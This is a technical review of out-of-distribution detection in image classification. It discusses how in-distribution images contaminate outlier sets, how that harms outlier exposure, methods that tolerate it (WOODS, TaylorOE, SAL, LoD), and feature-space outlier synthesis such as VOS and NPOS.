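A model can do the filtering instead, for example by removing every image that the classifier confidently assigns to a known class. This requires little labour, but it relies on the classifier's ability to tell ID from OOD images, which is what training on the outliers is supposed to improve. The classifier will miss ID objects that it fails to recognise, as ResNet-50 missed the oranges. It will also discard OOD images that it mistakes for known classes, and these are the most useful for training. The best detector that Bitterwolf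 and colleagues tested accepted 98% of pictures of the Galápagos fur seal as ID, often because the network classified them as sea lions. A filter based on that detector would remove almost all the fur seals from an outlier set, although they are genuine outliers.

Yang and colleagues tried to make such filtering more reliable by judging groups of images. Their method pools the labelled ID images with the unlabelled outlier set and divides them by their positions in feature space into groups (1,000 for CIFAR-10). If images labelled as one known class make up more than 80% of a group, the method assigns the group's unlabelled images to that class and moves them to the ID training data. It repeats the grouping in every pass through the data.

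This gave better detection than two filters based on each image's maximum softmax probability. One removed every image above a fixed threshold. The other removed a fixed share of the images from the start of training, and it did worst because the network made many mistakes early on and those mistakes accumulated.

However, the 80% rule works least well for the known classes that are most common in the outlier set. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of dogs, and the six dog breeds in Tiny ImageNet add about 3,000 unlabelled ones. In a group that mixed them in this proportion, labelled dogs would make up only 62.5%, so the method would leave the unlabelled dogs among the outliers. Some groups will have a high enough share of labelled dogs to pass the test, so the method would still remove some of the unlabelled ones.

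Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also object that filtering by groups leaves many wrongly sorted images. They use two thresholds on the energy score to sort the unlabelled images into ID images, outliers and uncertain images, and they discard the uncertain ones. This should make the other two sets purer, but it probably also removes OOD images that closely resemble a known class, since those are hard to sort with confidence.

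### Inspection by people

Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that building a clean and challenging test set requires checking the images by hand, because an automatic filter would have to solve the same problem that the test is meant to pose. They therefore checked every image themselves when they built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), a test set of 5,879 images in 64 classes.

They started from classes in existing datasets or newly collected images, and used WordNet definitions, biological classifications and Wikipedia to decide whether a class was OOD. A candidate had to fall outside every keyword of every ImageNet-1K class. This ruled out Sumatran orangutans but allowed northern elephant seals, which, unlike sea lions, have no external ears.

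They then checked each picture for known objects. Because a thousand classes are hard to keep in mind, they displayed a vision transformer's five most likely classes beside the picture. They removed the picture if a known object was even partly visible or if they were unsure. They also removed pictures that did not show the intended OOD object, such as photographs of animal tracks.

Makers of earlier test sets often gave this work to students or paid online workers. Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that doing it themselves let them research difficult cases and decide them more consistently. They did rely on species labels from iNaturalist, a site where people share and identify wildlife photographs, because they considered its experts reliable.

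Du and colleagues also checked the OOD test images for VOS by hand, to make sure that none contained the detector's known classes. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) lists the name and WordNet identifier of every class in its test set, so others can check the choices. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes that set as manually curated, with 31,807 images in 637 classes, more than five times as many images as NINCO.

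Such checks are manageable for a test set but can become too time-consuming for training data. At ten seconds per image, which is probably too low for difficult cases, one person would need about 16 hours to check 5,879 images. The 300K Random Images subset would take 833 hours, or about five months of full-time work. The 50,000 images that worked nearly as well for Hendrycks and colleagues would take about three and a half weeks. Estimating the contamination rate is much faster than removing the contamination, since a sample of 400 images would take little more than an hour.

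### From test sets to training sets

These audits mostly cover test images, so their percentages do not directly measure contamination in the outlier sets used for training. But researchers have taken both test images and training outliers from ImageNet-21K, so the same mistakes can occur in both.

The rates could still be quite different. Many of the audited images came from classes chosen to be difficult, and ImageNet-O consists of images that a classifier confidently assigned to known classes. This selection favours images that do show a known class. ImageNet-1K also has a thousand classes, which cover much of what people photograph. For a ten-class classifier, a random collection of web images would probably contain a smaller share of ID images. But the makers of the test sets tried to exclude the known classes, and someone who downloads millions of images may not.

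The most direct evidence about training comes from Yang and colleagues, who deliberately used the unfiltered Tiny ImageNet training set as outliers for CIFAR classifiers. At least nine of its 200 classes (4.5%) are kinds of cat or dog. If the training images resemble the test images, about 12% of the training set would be ID for CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues blame the ID images for a loss of classification accuracy. They consider such a mixture more realistic than a pure outlier set, since a web crawler can easily collect millions of images but removing the ID ones is expensive.

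### Overlap with the test data

Measuring detection fairly also requires comparing the outlier set with the OOD test images. If the two share images or classes, the classifier has already trained on the supposedly unfamiliar inputs, and its score overstates how well it will handle new ones. This overlap can occur even if the outlier set contains no ID examples.

Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR and ImageNet-1K images from their outlier data so that their classifiers would not train on the outliers used to test them. For example, they tested their CIFAR-10 classifier on CIFAR-100, and both datasets came from the collection that supplied the training outliers. Removing the exact images would still have left other pictures of the same subjects. Zhang and colleagues were stricter and kept whole test classes out of the outlier set, as did Wan and colleagues for their CIFAR classifiers.

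*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) attributes much of OE's success on standard benchmarks to similarity between the training outliers and the test outliers. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and 300K Random Images as the training outliers, OE raised the average AUROC on six test sets from 93.4% to 98.6%. The benefit mostly disappeared when ImageNet-1K was the ID data and the test images came from SSB.

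| Training | SSB-easy | SSB-hard |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 80.3 | 75.1 |
| OE with Places | 82.4 | 75.6 |
| OE with YFCC15M | 79.4 | 72.6 |

*AUROC in percent, higher is better, with the largest logit as the score; values from Wang and colleagues.*

To explain the difference, Wang and colleagues measured how far each OOD test set was from the training outliers, averaging the distances in feature space from each test image to its nearest neighbours among the outliers. Detection got worse as the distance increased, with both the small and the large datasets. A second measure of distance gave the same pattern. Replacing the 300K Random Images with YFCC15M, a much larger set of photographs, did not improve the CIFAR-10 results.

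Wang and colleagues' result is good evidence that OE works better when its outliers resemble the test data, but weaker evidence that test overlap inflated the scores. They measured similarity in feature space and did not count shared images or classes. Two pictures can be close in feature space because both show brick walls, even if neither is a copy of the other. Outlier sets also differ in ways other than distance, such as size and variety.

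Bitterwolf and colleagues classify 53.4% of the images in the large-scale test set SSB-easy, and 41.6% of those in SSB-hard, as ID for ImageNet-1K. Some of OE's apparent failure on these tests may therefore reflect errors in the test sets.

Outside a benchmark, it helps if the outliers resemble the inputs that the classifier will later receive. But a developer who adds unfamiliar bird species to the outlier set cannot use those species to estimate how well the classifier would detect other unfamiliar species.

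## How much does contamination harm training, and can training tolerate it?

Removing every ID image from a large outlier set by hand could take months. A developer may prefer to leave them in, if they do little damage or if the training method can cope with them. Researchers usually describe such a set as a mixture,

P_set = (1 − π) P_in + π P_out.

One model of contaminated data draws each example from the ID distribution P_in with probability 1 − π, the contamination rate, and from an unfamiliar distribution P_out with probability π. Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, apply this model to the unlabelled inputs that a deployed classifier receives, and Fukuda and Aizawa apply it to uncleaned outlier sets. The model assumes that the hidden ID examples resemble the labelled ones and have the same class proportions. This simplifies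 the mathematics, but the assumption often fails for web images.

### The ideal solution under contamination

The following calculation does not come from a published source. It finds the probabilities that minimise the OE objective for a network that can fit any function and is trained on unlimited data.

Take an ID input of class y that could never come from P_out. It occurs in the labelled data, where its loss is −log p_y, and also in the outlier set, where its loss is −(1/K) Σ_i log p_i for K classes. The outlier term has weight λ, and only a share 1 − π of the outlier set is ID, so for this input the outlier loss counts c = λ(1 − π) times as much as the classification loss. The total is

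−(1 + c/K) log p_y − (c/K) Σ_{i≠y} log p_i.

A weighted sum of negative logarithms is smallest when each probability is proportional to its weight. The weights add up to 1 + c, so

p_y = (1 + c/K) / (1 + c).

With λ = 0.5 and ten classes, the ideal probability of the true class for an in-distribution example is 0.96 at a contamination rate of 10%, 0.82 at 50% and 0.71 at 95%. A true outlier occurs only in the outlier set, so its ideal probability for every class stays at 0.10.

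Contamination therefore makes the ideal network less confident about ID inputs, but the network is still more confident about them than about outliers. This also holds for ambiguous ID images. If the correct class probabilities for an image are q_i, the ideal output is (q_i + c/K) / (1 + c). This keeps the classes in the same order, so the network predicts the same class as before and its accuracy need not fall.

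### Why real training does worse

The ideal solution changes if some inputs could be either ID or OOD. Suppose an input, perhaps a blurry picture of an animal that might be a cat but is more often something else, is ten times as likely under P_out as under P_in. The outlier loss for this input then counts λ[(1 − π) + 10π] times as much as the classification loss.

| Contamination rate | Clear ID input | Ambiguous input, probably OOD | Gap |
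|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| 95% | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.09 |

*Ideal probability of the ID class, with λ = 0.5 and ten classes.*

The order is still correct at 95% contamination, but the gap is so narrow that a small error in the network's estimate could reverse the order. At 10% contamination, the gap is almost as wide as with a clean set.

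Training also stops long before a network reaches the ideal solution. Fukuda and Aizawa fine-tuned their classifiers with 128 images from the outlier set in each step, of which only about six were true outliers at 95% contamination. If one pass covers the 25,000 labelled images, 50 passes include about 62,500 true outliers, compared with 1.25 million from a clean set.

Fukuda and Aizawa argue that ID images hidden among the outliers also affect training more strongly than the outliers do. The OE term pushes a logit down in proportion to its class's probability minus 1/K. In a ten-class network, a hidden cat photograph with a "cat" probability of 0.999 therefore gets a push of 0.899, while an unfamiliar object whose highest class probability is 0.50 gets a push of only 0.40. The labelled cat photographs do little to counter this at first, because the network already classifies them correctly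 and their gradients are close to zero; those gradients grow only after the network's confidence has fallen.

Fukuda and Aizawa checked part of this argument on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 10,000 outliers. In a classifier that had not yet trained on outliers, the OE loss tended to be higher for the ID images than for the outliers. After OE training at a contamination rate of 90%, the loss was low for both groups, so the network had flattened its predictions for the hidden ID images as well as for the outliers.

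Memorisation could add to the harm. The labelled ID images and those hidden in the outlier data are different photographs, so a flexible network could memorise high confidence for the first group and low confidence for the second without learning anything that applies to a new photograph. The experiments do not separate this effect from the others.

### How much detection suffered

To measure the harm, Fukuda and Aizawa split the 50,000 CIFAR training images in half. They used one half as labelled ID data and mixed the other into 300K Random Images as hidden contamination. They scored all inputs with the energy score and averaged the results over six OOD test sets and five training runs.

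| Contamination rate | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.31 | 50.14 |
| 10% | 4.57 | 50.54 |
| 25% | 5.21 | 52.54 |
| 50% | 6.63 | 57.78 |
| 90% | 16.76 | 78.01 |
| 95% | 28.06 | 82.28 |
| No outlier set | 33.35 | 74.67 |

*Average FPR95 of OE in percent, lower is better; values from Fukuda and Aizawa.*

A contamination rate of 10% worsened results by less than half a percentage point on both datasets. OE still did far better than training without outliers when half the set was ID. On CIFAR-10, OE still helped slightly at a rate of 95%, but on CIFAR-100 a rate of 90% or more was worse than using no outliers. AUROC on CIFAR-100 was also lower with a set that was 90% ID (74.6%) than without outliers (79.5%).

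Most of the audited test sets drawn from ImageNet classes were between 20% and 60% ID. If training sets were similarly contaminated, these results suggest that OE's performance would drop moderately rather than collapse.

Katz-Samuels and colleagues ran a similar experiment on CIFAR-100 with the same outlier source. Over five test sets, the FPR95 of OE averaged 45.0% with pure outliers, 53.1% at 50% contamination and 75.4% at 95%. Without outlier training, their classifier averaged 72.1% with the energy score and 79.9% with MSP, so whether a heavily contaminated set is worse than none depends partly on the score used for comparison. Contamination damaged detection much more than classification, where accuracy was 75.0% with pure outliers, 73.0% at 50% contamination and 73.6% at 95%.

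The test images in both experiments were mostly far-OOD, such as house numbers, textures and scenery. *LoD* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a harder test, with six CIFAR-10 classes as known and the other four as unknown. OE's FPR95 rose from 6.4% at 10% contamination to 13.8% at 50% and 30.8% at 90%. Contamination was clearly harmful here too, although the outlier set contained the same four unknown classes as the test set, which makes detection easier than it would be for entirely new classes.

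All of these experiments used random ID images as contaminants, but real contamination can be concentrated in a few classes and affect them much more than the low overall rate suggests. Six of the 200 classes in Tiny ImageNet are dog breeds, so about 3% of its training images show dogs, whereas dogs make up 10% of CIFAR-10. If those images look like CIFAR-10's dogs, c for the dog class is 0.5 × 0.03 / 0.10 = 0.15, and the ideal probability of "dog" falls to 0.88. If the same 3% were spread evenly over the ten classes, the ideal probability for each class would be 0.99.

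Contamination may also undo the benefit of methods that train on difficult outliers. DivOE, which alters outliers to make them harder, improved on OE in fine-tuning with clean outliers. At 50% contamination, however, Fukuda and Aizawa found that it was slightly worse than OE on both CIFAR datasets (56.9% compared with 54.6% on CIFAR-100). *ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) carries a similar risk because it trains on auxiliary images that the current network scores as less clearly OOD, and hidden ID images would tend to have low outlier scores too.

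### Learning from a mixture with constraints

Katz-Samuels and colleagues accept contamination from the start. Their method, WOODS (Wild OOD detection sans Supervision), trains on wild data, the unlabelled inputs a classifier receives after deployment. They argue that wild data are nearly free and often resemble the inputs the detector will later judge more closely than outliers collected offline do.

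WOODS trains the detector to reject as many wild inputs as possible under two constraints. The detector may reject at most 5% of the labelled ID examples, and its classification loss must stay below a limit, which Katz-Samuels and colleagues set at twice the original classifier's loss.

The first constraint is what makes the mixture usable. If a detector accepts a share F of OOD inputs and rejects a share R of ID inputs, then

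share of wild inputs accepted = π × F + (1 − π) × (1 − R).

With R held at 5%, the second part of the sum is fixed, so the detector can lower the total only by accepting fewer OOD inputs. This doesn't require knowing which wild inputs are OOD. If 10% of the wild inputs are OOD, a perfect detector accepts 85.5% of the wild data, and a detector with an F of 50% accepts 90.5%.

The method's weakness is that it magnifies measurement errors. In this example, a 50-point improvement in F changes the observable total by only five points, so any error in measuring the total becomes ten times as large in the estimate of F. For a fixed detector and 25,000 wild inputs, chance alone gives that estimate a standard error of about two percentage points. If only 1% of the wild inputs were OOD, the standard error would be about 15 points.

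Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove a bound with the same dependence. With high probability, the detector's loss on OOD inputs exceeds the best achievable loss by at most a constant times (ε_n + ε_m)/π, where ε_n and ε_m are estimation errors that shrink as the numbers of labelled and wild examples grow. The proof covers only two-class problems and assumes that the constrained problem is solved exactly. The bound is also informative only if the network cannot fit random labels, which large networks often can. Katz-Samuels and colleagues conjecture that their training procedure limits this ability.

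In practice, WOODS accepts an input if its energy score is below zero. Counting acceptances gives no useful gradient, so the method replaces the count with a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. It also turns the constraints into penalties. If the network still violates a constraint by more than a set tolerance during a pass through the data, the method increases that constraint's penalty afterward.

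Contamination harmed WOODS less than it harmed OE when both used 300K Random Images. At 90% contamination on CIFAR-100, WOODS had an average FPR95 of 54.3% over the five test sets, compared with 73.6% for OE. With pure outliers, WOODS was slightly worse, at 46.6% compared with 45.0% for OE.

In a separate experiment, the wild outliers came from the same source as the test outliers. For example, a detector tested on house numbers had trained on a mixture of CIFAR-100 images and other house numbers. At a contamination rate of 90%, the average FPR95 was 11.5% for WOODS and 18.9% for OE.

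OE therefore did much better with a set that was 90% ID but contained the kind of outlier it was tested on (18.9%) than with a pure set of random web images (45.0%). In these tests, matching the outliers to future inputs mattered more than excluding ID data. But each detector had to recognise only the one kind of outlier in its wild data, and a real deployment might encounter new kinds later.

### Ignoring the most confident predictions

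TaylorOE, the method of Fukuda and Aizawa, needs no wild data and changes only the outlier loss. It limits the very large values of −log p that classes with tiny probabilities contribute to that loss. It starts from the Taylor series

−log p = Σ_{n=1}^∞ (1 − p)^n / n

and keeps only the first t terms. The shortened sum is close to −log p when p is large, but it levels off as p approaches zero. With t = 20 it never exceeds 3.6, while −log p grows without limit.

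The paper has n! in the denominator where it should have n, since with n! the infinite series would equal e^(1−p) − 1 instead of −log p. This is probably only a misprint. With n!, all values of t above ten would give practically the same loss, but Fukuda and Aizawa report their best results on one CIFAR-10 test at t = 20 for one contamination rate and t = 30 for another.

The effect on training is easiest to see in the gradients. With n in the denominator, the gradient with respect to the logit of class j is

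(1/K) [p_j Σ_i g_i − g_j], where g_i = 1 − (1 − p_i)^t.

In ordinary OE, every g_i equals 1, which gives p_j − 1/K again. In TaylorOE, g_i is close to zero for any class whose probability is far below 1/t. The table compares a hidden cat photograph with an outlier, the school bus that a ten-class network mistakes for a truck.

| Image | Highest probability | Each other class | Gradient, OE | Gradient, TaylorOE with t = 20 |
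|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden cat | 0.9991 | 0.0001 | 0.90 | 0.002 |
| School bus | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.14 |

*Calculated gradient with respect to the logit of the predicted class.*

OE pushes both images towards uniform predictions with similar force. TaylorOE almost ignores the cat and still corrects the bus, though more gently.

| Contamination rate | WOODS, CIFAR-10 | TaylorOE, CIFAR-10 | WOODS, CIFAR-100 | TaylorOE, CIFAR-100 |
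|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.4 | 4.3 | 47.8 | 41.5 |
| 50% | 5.8 | 5.2 | 48.0 | 42.8 |
| 90% | 11.9 | 8.7 | 59.9 | 50.9 |
| 95% | 17.8 | 11.4 | 65.9 | 61.3 |

*Average FPR95 in percent, lower is better; values from Fukuda and Aizawa.*

TaylorOE did better than no outlier training in every case, including the two in which OE did worse. On CIFAR-100, going from a clean outlier set to one that was 90% ID raised TaylorOE's FPR95 by 9.4 points and OE's by 27.9 points. Some of TaylorOE's advantage is unrelated to contamination, because it was already 8.7 points better than OE with clean outliers on CIFAR-100, perhaps for the same reason that other alternatives to OE's loss have helped.

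The method relies on the classifier being more confident about hidden ID images than about outliers. If the network gave the school bus a truck probability of 0.9991, TaylorOE would ignore it just as it ignores the cat, even though the network has most to learn from this kind of outlier. Fukuda and Aizawa acknowledge that their loss reduces the influence of hard examples, and suggest that this may be one reason it did not consistently work well with DivOE.

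The number of terms, t, also needs tuning. In the CIFAR-10 test, the best t was 20 at a contamination rate of 90% and 30 at 50%. For CIFAR-100 it was 300, the largest value tried, because probabilities are lower when spread over a hundred classes. A developer who does not know the contamination rate would have to find t by trial on validation data.

### Filtering wild data by gradients

*How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2024) proposes SAL (Separate And Learn), which first selects probable outliers from the wild data and then trains on them.

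It begins with a classifier trained on the labelled ID data and calculates the average gradient of the loss over those data. For each wild input, it treats the predicted class as correct, calculates the gradient of the loss and subtracts the average. A confident prediction produces a small gradient because the loss is close to zero. The gradient for the predicted class's logit has a size of 0.01 when that class has a probability of 0.99, and 0.40 when the probability is 0.60. Outliers should therefore tend to have larger gradients.

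SAL then finds the direction in which the wild gradients extend furthest from the average. This direction is the top singular vector, the unit vector v that maximises Σ_i ⟨v, g_i⟩², where g_i is the gradient for input i after the subtraction. The filtering score for input i is ⟨v, g_i⟩², the squared length of g_i along v. SAL keeps inputs that score above a threshold, set so that about 95% of the labelled ID examples fall below it, and trains a detector to separate these inputs from the labelled ID data.

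The choice of direction made a large difference. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and 90% contamination, SAL's FPR95 averaged 1.9%. When Du and colleagues replaced its score with GradNorm, an earlier score based on a gradient's overall size, FPR95 rose to 23.8%.

When the wild outliers were textures, the filter mistakenly kept 1.8% of the hidden ID images and missed 17% of the outliers for CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-100, it mistakenly kept 3.7% of the ID images and missed 30% of the outliers.

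The selected set is more contaminated than these error rates might suggest. Suppose 900 of 1,000 wild images are ID, the default proportion in the SAL experiments. The CIFAR-100 filter would keep about 33 ID images and 70 outliers, so 32% of the selected set would still be ID. The CIFAR-10 filter would keep about 16 ID images and 83 outliers, so 16% would be ID. SAL thus reduces contamination from a level at which OE did badly to one at which OE lost relatively little, but the subsequent training must still tolerate some ID images.

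Du and colleagues also prove bounds on the filter's errors, which hold with a probability of at least 0.9 under their assumptions. The share of hidden ID inputs that it mistakes for outliers is at most

(8β/T) R\* + O((1/T) √(d/n)) + O((1/T) √(d/((1 − π)m))).

T is the filtering threshold and R\* is the lowest achievable loss on the ID task. The constant β limits how quickly the gradient can change, d is the number of parameters in the classifier, and n and m are the numbers of labelled and wild examples. With enough data, the last two terms vanish. The remaining error is small if the classifier can learn the ID task almost perfectly, which fits the better results on CIFAR-10.

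The bound on missed outliers depends on ζ, a measure of how much the wild data differ from the ID data. Its main term is zero if ζ is at least 2.011√(8βR\*) + 1.011√π. Outliers that closely resemble the known classes make ζ smaller, so the guarantee is weakest for near-OOD inputs. Another theorem bounds the final detector's error. One term in that bound is proportional to R\*(1 − π)/π, which is eleven times as large at a contamination rate of 99% as at 90%.

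The theorems require the number of labelled examples to grow in proportion to the number of parameters. The experiments used only 25,000 labelled images, with a type of network that has around two million parameters. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect the filter to work but does not guarantee these results.

### Filtering by deliberate mislabelling

Geng and colleagues object that a classifier trained only on ID data tends to fit outliers into its K known classes, and that a filtering threshold is hard to choose without pure OOD examples. Their method, LoD (Loss-difference OOD detection), gives every wild input the same new label, "class K + 1", and trains a classifier on all K + 1 classes. This mislabels only the ID images hidden among the wild inputs.

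A cat photograph hidden in the wild set resembles the labelled cats, so the network is trained to give similar images different labels, and the photograph's loss stays high. An unfamiliar object doesn't resemble any labelled class, so its loss falls quickly. Suppose 90% of the wild set is ID. With unlimited data and no overlap between ID and outlier images, minimising the published objective would give a hidden ID image a probability of 0.9/1.9, or 0.47, for the extra class. Its loss would be 0.75, while the loss of a true outlier would approach zero.

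LoD averages each wild input's loss over all of training and uses k-means clustering to split the averages into two groups. It treats the low-loss group as outliers and trains a detector on them, much as SAL does. If the network memorised the wrong labels, the losses of the hidden ID images would fall too, so Geng and colleagues put three labelled images in each batch for every wild one. Results kept improving as they extended training from 100 to 500 passes, so memorisation was not a problem within that range.

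K-means always returns two groups, even if the data have only one kind of input. So if a classifier received no unfamiliar inputs for a period, LoD would still pick out some ID images as outliers. WOODS and SAL would also have nothing useful to learn from such data, but the threshold in SAL should limit the number of mistakes.

| Method | CIFAR-100, other datasets as OOD | CIFAR-10, six known and four unfamiliar classes | Tiny ImageNet, some classes unfamiliar |
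|---|---|---|---|
| OE | 18.9 | 30.8 | 82.3 |
| WOODS | 11.5 | 32.3 | 74.6 |
| SAL | 1.9 | 13.0 | 48.4 |
| LoD | 1.6 | 2.6 | 47.6 |

*FPR95 in percent at a contamination rate of 90%, lower is better; WOODS in the first column from Katz-Samuels and colleagues, all other values from Geng and colleagues.*

SAL and LoD both almost solve the first test, with a negligible difference between them. Their papers list WOODS at 7.8% on this test, but that result came from WOODS-alt, a variant with a small separate network for detection. Katz-Samuels and colleagues did not expect this variant to do as well as WOODS when the test outliers differ from the wild ones.

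The other two tests are harder because the known and unfamiliar classes come from the same dataset. LoD has a clear advantage on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, LoD and SAL both accept almost half of the unfamiliar images, but LoD has a better AUROC, at 91.6% compared with 86.7%.

In all three tests, the wild data contained the same kinds of outlier as the test data. These methods are therefore very good at finding more examples of outliers already present in a contaminated set. The results in the table are weaker evidence about kinds of outlier that first appear after training. When the wild outliers came from 300K Random Images and the test images came from elsewhere, WOODS and TaylorOE had FPR95 values above 50% on CIFAR-100 at the same contamination rate.

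### When wild data are unavailable

WOODS, SAL and LoD rely on inputs that a classifier receives after it is deployed, so they cannot help before then. A company that wants to test a driving system before putting it on the road, or a hospital that must approve a diagnostic tool before using it on patients, needs some protection against unfamiliar inputs from the first day of use.

Useful outliers may be slow to arrive even after deployment. The experiments usually assumed that at least 5% or 10% of wild inputs were OOD. If the true share were one in a thousand, 25,000 inputs would contain about 25 outliers, probably too few to represent the variety that could appear later. The rarest unfamiliar inputs may also be the most dangerous, and a developer would not want to wait for them.

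The wild ID inputs may also differ from the labelled ones. The mixture formula assumes that they come from the same distribution, and the experiments ensured this by splitting one dataset in half. A deployed camera might produce darker or blurrier pictures than those in the training data. Rejecting blurry pictures of dogs would then improve WOODS's training objective, because its constraint protects only ID inputs that resemble the labelled ones. SAL and LoD could also misclassify those pictures as outliers.

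Tuning is also a problem, because Katz-Samuels and colleagues chose the settings for WOODS using pure OOD examples, which a developer with only a mixture would not have. In an alternative they describe, the developer takes the candidate detectors that accept 95% of held-out ID examples and picks the one that accepts the fewest held-out wild inputs. This method follows from the same equation as WOODS and becomes unreliable in the same way when outliers are rare.

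TaylorOE doesn't have to wait for deployment because it can use any contaminated collection, including one downloaded from the web. But the collection must still contain suitable outliers, and no such collection may be available for rare bird species, medical scans or objects in street scenes.

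## How are outliers generated in a model's feature space?

A developer with no suitable outlier collection can compute outliers from the ID data alone. One way is to generate them as feature vectors, the lists of numbers that a network's next-to-last layer computes for its inputs. The last layer then trains on these vectors as if they came from unfamiliar pictures. Du and colleagues' VOS (Virtual Outlier Synthesis) applied this idea to object detectors and image classifiers. Later methods mostly change the rule for where in feature space to place outliers.

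### Why vectors are easier to generate than pictures

A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 30,000 numbers, and choosing them at random almost always produces static. An algorithm has to model how pictures are put together to produce a plausible unfamiliar object, which usually means training a separate generator. Du and colleagues tried a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network makes pictures while a second learns to distinguish them from real ones. The results were unstable. With GAN outliers, FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 37.3% for one classifier and 83.7% for another, compared with 24.9% and 22.5% for VOS.

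A feature vector typically has between a few hundred and about a thousand numbers. The classifier places pictures of the same class close together, so a few simple statistics can roughly describe each class. Turning a vector into logits takes one matrix multiplication, so trying thousands of candidates takes little compute.

A generated vector enters the network at its last layer, so its loss directly adjusts only that layer and anything after it. The earlier layers, which determine where a real picture of a moose falls in feature space, still learn only from ID pictures. Training can therefore make the last layer reject a region without ensuring that unfamiliar pictures fall there.

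### How VOS generates an outlier

VOS trains the network normally for the first two thirds of the schedule, because the classes are not distinct enough in feature space at the beginning. It keeps a queue of recent feature vectors for each class. Each queue holds 1,000 vectors for PASCAL VOC, a dataset of everyday objects in 20 classes, and 300 for Berkeley DeepDrive, where some classes have few objects. New vectors replace the oldest ones, so the queues stay current as the network changes.

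From N stored vectors h_i with classes y_i, of which N_k belong to class k, VOS estimates a mean for each class and one covariance matrix for all of them:

μ_k = (1/N_k) Σ_{i: y_i = k} h_i

Σ = (1/N) Σ_k Σ_{i: y_i = k} (h_i − μ_k)(h_i − μ_k)ᵀ

It then models each class as a Gaussian with its own mean μ_k and the shared covariance Σ. It draws 10,000 random vectors from each Gaussian and keeps the least likely one, the one with the greatest Mahalanobis distance from the class mean.

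Du and colleagues also tried keeping several vectors per class. FPR95 rose from 54.7% with one vector to 76.3% with ten. The rise was not steady, with 69.7% at four vectors and 60.1% at eight. These tests are weak evidence of performance on unfamiliar classes, because the OOD images were PASCAL VOC photographs with added speckle noise.

### The loss and its signs

The stated aim is for ID examples to have negative energy and outliers positive energy. The VOS paper first writes this as a count of errors,

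average over outliers of 1{E(v) > 0} + average over ID examples of 1{E(x) ≤ 0},

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. These signs are the wrong way round. The formula counts an error whenever an outlier has positive energy or an ID example has negative energy, which is exactly what training should achieve. The conditions should be E(v) ≤ 0 and E(x) > 0.

The mistake does not carry over to the smooth loss that VOS uses in training. After simplification, this is

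average over outliers of log(1 + e^{−φ(E(v))}) + average over ID examples of log(1 + e^{φ(E(x))}).

Here φ is a small network that turns the energy into another number. If φ left the energy unchanged, an outlier with an energy of 3 would have a loss of 0.05, and one with an energy of −3 would have a loss of 3.05. The loss therefore matches the aim as long as φ increases with energy. The formula doesn't guarantee this, but VOS makes its decisions from the output of φ, so detection would work either way.

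VOS adds this loss to the detector's ordinary loss with a weight of 0.1. For object detection, it also gives each class a learned weight inside the energy score, because some classes are much more common than others. With constant weights, FPR95 on Berkeley DeepDrive was five points worse.

### What VOS achieved

| Method | COCO | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score, no outliers | 60.06 | 54.97 |
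| GAN outliers | 57.03 | 50.61 |
| CSI | 47.10 | 37.06 |
| VOS | 44.27 | 35.54 |

*FPR95 in percent, with ID as the positive class, for a detector trained on Berkeley DeepDrive with the ResNet-50 network; unfamiliar objects came from two other photograph collections. Values from Du and colleagues.*

VOS did far better than training with GAN-generated outliers, and the detector found known objects as well as before. VOS's lead over CSI, which trains on rotated copies of in-distribution images, is much less certain, because the gaps are 2.8 and 1.5 points and the VOS results had standard deviations of 2.0 and 1.7 points over three runs. On PASCAL VOC, with COCO as the source of unfamiliar objects, VOS was 9.4 points better than the next-best method.

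In a second experiment on PASCAL VOC, Du and colleagues replaced the VOS outliers with plain Gaussian noise and got an AUROC of 86.0%, compared with 88.7% for VOS and 83.7% for the energy score without outlier training. Noise that ignored the classes therefore brought almost half of the improvement, so it is unclear how much the position of the outliers matters. Adding noise to real ID features lowered the AUROC to 68.0%.

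### What "least likely" means in many dimensions

A calculation not in the VOS paper suggests why position might matter less than expected. It compares how far an ordinary sample and a one-in-10,000 sample lie from the mean of a standard Gaussian, which has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction.

| Dimensions | Ordinary sample (median) | One in 10,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
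| 10 | 3.1 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 128 | 11.3 | 14.0 | 1.2 |
| 512 | 22.6 | 25.3 | 1.1 |

The least likely of 10,000 samples from a standard Gaussian lies far outside the cluster in two dimensions, but in 512 dimensions it is only about 12% farther from the mean than an ordinary sample. The squared distance is a sum of 512 random terms that average 1 each. Unusually large and small terms mostly cancel, so the sum stays close to 512, with a standard deviation of 32. Even a one-in-10,000 sum is about 640. The same ratios hold for any Gaussian if Mahalanobis distance replaces ordinary distance.

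Each logit is a weighted sum of the features. If the Gaussian described a class perfectly, the logits of a VOS outlier would therefore differ from the class average by only about 12% more than those of an ordinary member of the class, and the last layer would have very little to learn from. VOS's gains probably depend on how real features differ from the Gaussian. For example, many networks produce only non-negative features, while a Gaussian sample can contain negative values.

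### Starting from boundary points

Tao, Du and colleagues (2023) object in *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* that real features may not follow a Gaussian distribution. Their method, NPOS, uses the distances between neighbouring feature vectors to estimate where ID data are sparse.

NPOS first scales each ID vector to length 1 and measures the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. It treats the vectors with the largest distances as boundary points. It then adds Gaussian noise to each boundary point to generate several candidate outliers, and keeps the one farthest from its k-th nearest ID neighbour.

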